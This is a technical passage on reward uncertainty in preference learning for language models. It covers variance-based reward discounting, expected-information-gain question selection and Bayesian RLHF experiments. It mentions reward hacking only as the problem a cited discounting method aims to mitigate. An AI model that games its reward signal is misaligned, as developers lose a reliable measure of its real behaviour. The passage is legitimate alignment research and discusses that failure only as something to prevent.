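The effective-reward formula works with any distribution, including one that describes differences between people. Suppose judges' utilities for response A have a known mean of 1 and a variance of 2. Judges all have the same utility for response B, but we are uncertain about its value, and our estimate has mean 1 and variance 2. With normal distributions and β = 1, both responses get an effective reward of 0. If more votes confirm B's mean, its effective reward rises towards 1, but A's stays at 0 because more votes don't reduce the variance between judges. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* discounts rewards for both kinds of uncertainty together, so answers that people disagree about lose reward even when their average is well known.

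There is a reasonable case for such a discount. When a system gives everyone the same answer, one that is acceptable to all may be better than one that delights half its users and harms the rest. If utilities are comparable between people, the exact pessimistic rule is a social welfare function that gives extra weight to whoever is worst off. Disagreement can also mean that the right answer depends on information the system lacks, such as the user's age or country, and a cautious answer or a clarifying question may then be better. Some of the measured variance also comes from judges' mistakes, which are more likely on difficult questions.

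The case against penalising utility variance by default is stronger. The penalty favours bland answers, and collecting more data doesn't fix this. It can also exclude information that matters greatly to a minority. In the Pell Grant example, mentioning the grant has an average benefit of 1.2, but at β = 1 the exact rule gives −0.78. The variance rule gives −8.48, far below what any user experiences, because it counts the large gains as risk. A system that can tailor its answers or offer several doesn't have to avoid disagreement, and a divisive item can improve a menu, as sea urchin did in the sushi example.

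A further, technical objection is that comparisons determine only the variance of utility differences, not the variance of a single response's utility, so how contested a response appears depends on the reference response. If two responses divide people in the same way, each looks uncontroversial when the other is the reference. Anyone who penalizes contested answers should therefore state the reference and set this penalty separately from the one for estimation uncertainty.

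### Choosing questions by expected information gain

Uncertainty also helps us decide what to ask next. The expected information gain of a question is the entropy of its predicted answer minus the average entropy that would remain if we knew the reward function. Entropy measures unpredictability, and for a choice between two options it ranges from 0 when the outcome is certain to 1 bit when both are equally likely.

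The subtraction separates ignorance from a known division of opinion. The first section described two evenly split pairs, one with four votes and one with a million. The predicted next answer has an entropy of 1 bit for both pairs. With a uniform prior on the win rate, the expected information gain from one more vote is 0.11 bits for the first pair and less than a millionth of a bit for the second. A program that always asked about the pair with a predicted win rate nearest 50% would treat the two alike.

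For a linear reward with a Laplace posterior, the gain is approximately

½ log₂(1 + p(1 − p) dᵀH⁻¹d),

where d is the difference between the options' features, H is the posterior precision matrix and p is the predicted win rate. After the 100 near-even votes about citing sources in the section on reward uncertainty, another such vote is worth about 0.007 bits. A vote between evenly matched responses that differ only in whether they give an example is worth 0.16 bits. Zhu and colleagues suggest a similar rule for pure exploration, which picks the pair whose feature difference past comparisons cover least.

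Some information about the reward function isn't useful, such as which of two terrible answers is worse. Cercola and colleagues' method, Bayesian RLHF, therefore combines exploration with a preference for strong candidates. It draws one reward function from the posterior and takes the candidate with the highest reward under it. It then chooses a rival using two standardised scores. One favours candidates likely to win, and the other favours candidates whose win probability against the first candidate has a large posterior variance. A weight α sets the balance, from α = 0 for variance alone to α = 1 for strength alone. The variance score serves a similar purpose to expected information gain, but the method doesn't compute the gain itself.

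On the test function used for comparison, the method's final error was 44% lower than a Gaussian process's with two inputs. With five inputs, the method reached the Gaussian process's final error 200 comparisons earlier. The two differed in their reward models as well as in how they chose questions, so a separate test that varied only α gives better evidence about the choice of questions. Over 38 runs, intermediate values of α needed the fewest comparisons, and 0.5 did best.

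In their second task, they trained a reward model from a language model with 70 million parameters, using another reward model in place of human judges. The table gives accuracy on unseen pairs.

| Training comparisons | Random pairs | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 (average of three runs) | 56.1% | 59.6% | 59.7% | 59.3% |
| 3,500 (one run) | 54.9% | 58.7% | 61.6% | 63.5% |

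Training on 1,400 chosen comparisons gave higher accuracy than training on 3,500 random ones, but accuracy with random pairs fell as the data grew, which suggests that noise accounts for part of the difference. The best result with 3,500 comparisons came from α = 1, which ignores the variance when choosing the rival response, so comparing good responses may have helped more than measuring uncertainty. Cercola and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test the method with human judges or use it to produce a finished policy.

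Earlier evidence is also mixed. The original RLHF work chose questions by ensemble disagreement, which made results worse on some tasks. According to Afrin and Shihab, Gleave and Irving found in 2022 that, for language reward models, this method was no better than choosing questions at random.

The error bar on a single reward includes the prompt's constant, so a program that picks prompts by the width of their error bars can keep choosing the same prompts without narrowing those error bars. Picking prompts by expected information gain avoids this, because expected information gain depends only on how well an answer would distinguish between reward functions.

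### Why better pairs don't reveal correlations

By the same reasoning, choosing pairs carefully can't distinguish the two models from the section on pairwise comparisons, which predict the same win rate for every pair but have different correlations between options 2 and 3. By Bayes' rule, each answer multiplies the odds between the models by the ratio of the probabilities they assign to that answer. For any separate pairwise vote, this ratio is 1, so the odds never change, even if a program chooses each pair based on all the earlier answers.

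Cherapanamjeri and colleagues proved that infinitely many models share any given set of win rates. Pairwise votes can rule out models with other win rates, but they don't change the relative probabilities that the prior gave to models with the same win rates. If we already know that all the means are equal, a pairwise vote has zero expected information gain about the correlations.

A best-of-three choice distinguishes the two models. If both start out equally likely, each answer provides an expected 0.004 bits of information, approximately, which is small but accumulates over many answers. A program that selects questions can obtain such answers only if it can ask for three-way choices or several linked comparisons from the same judge.
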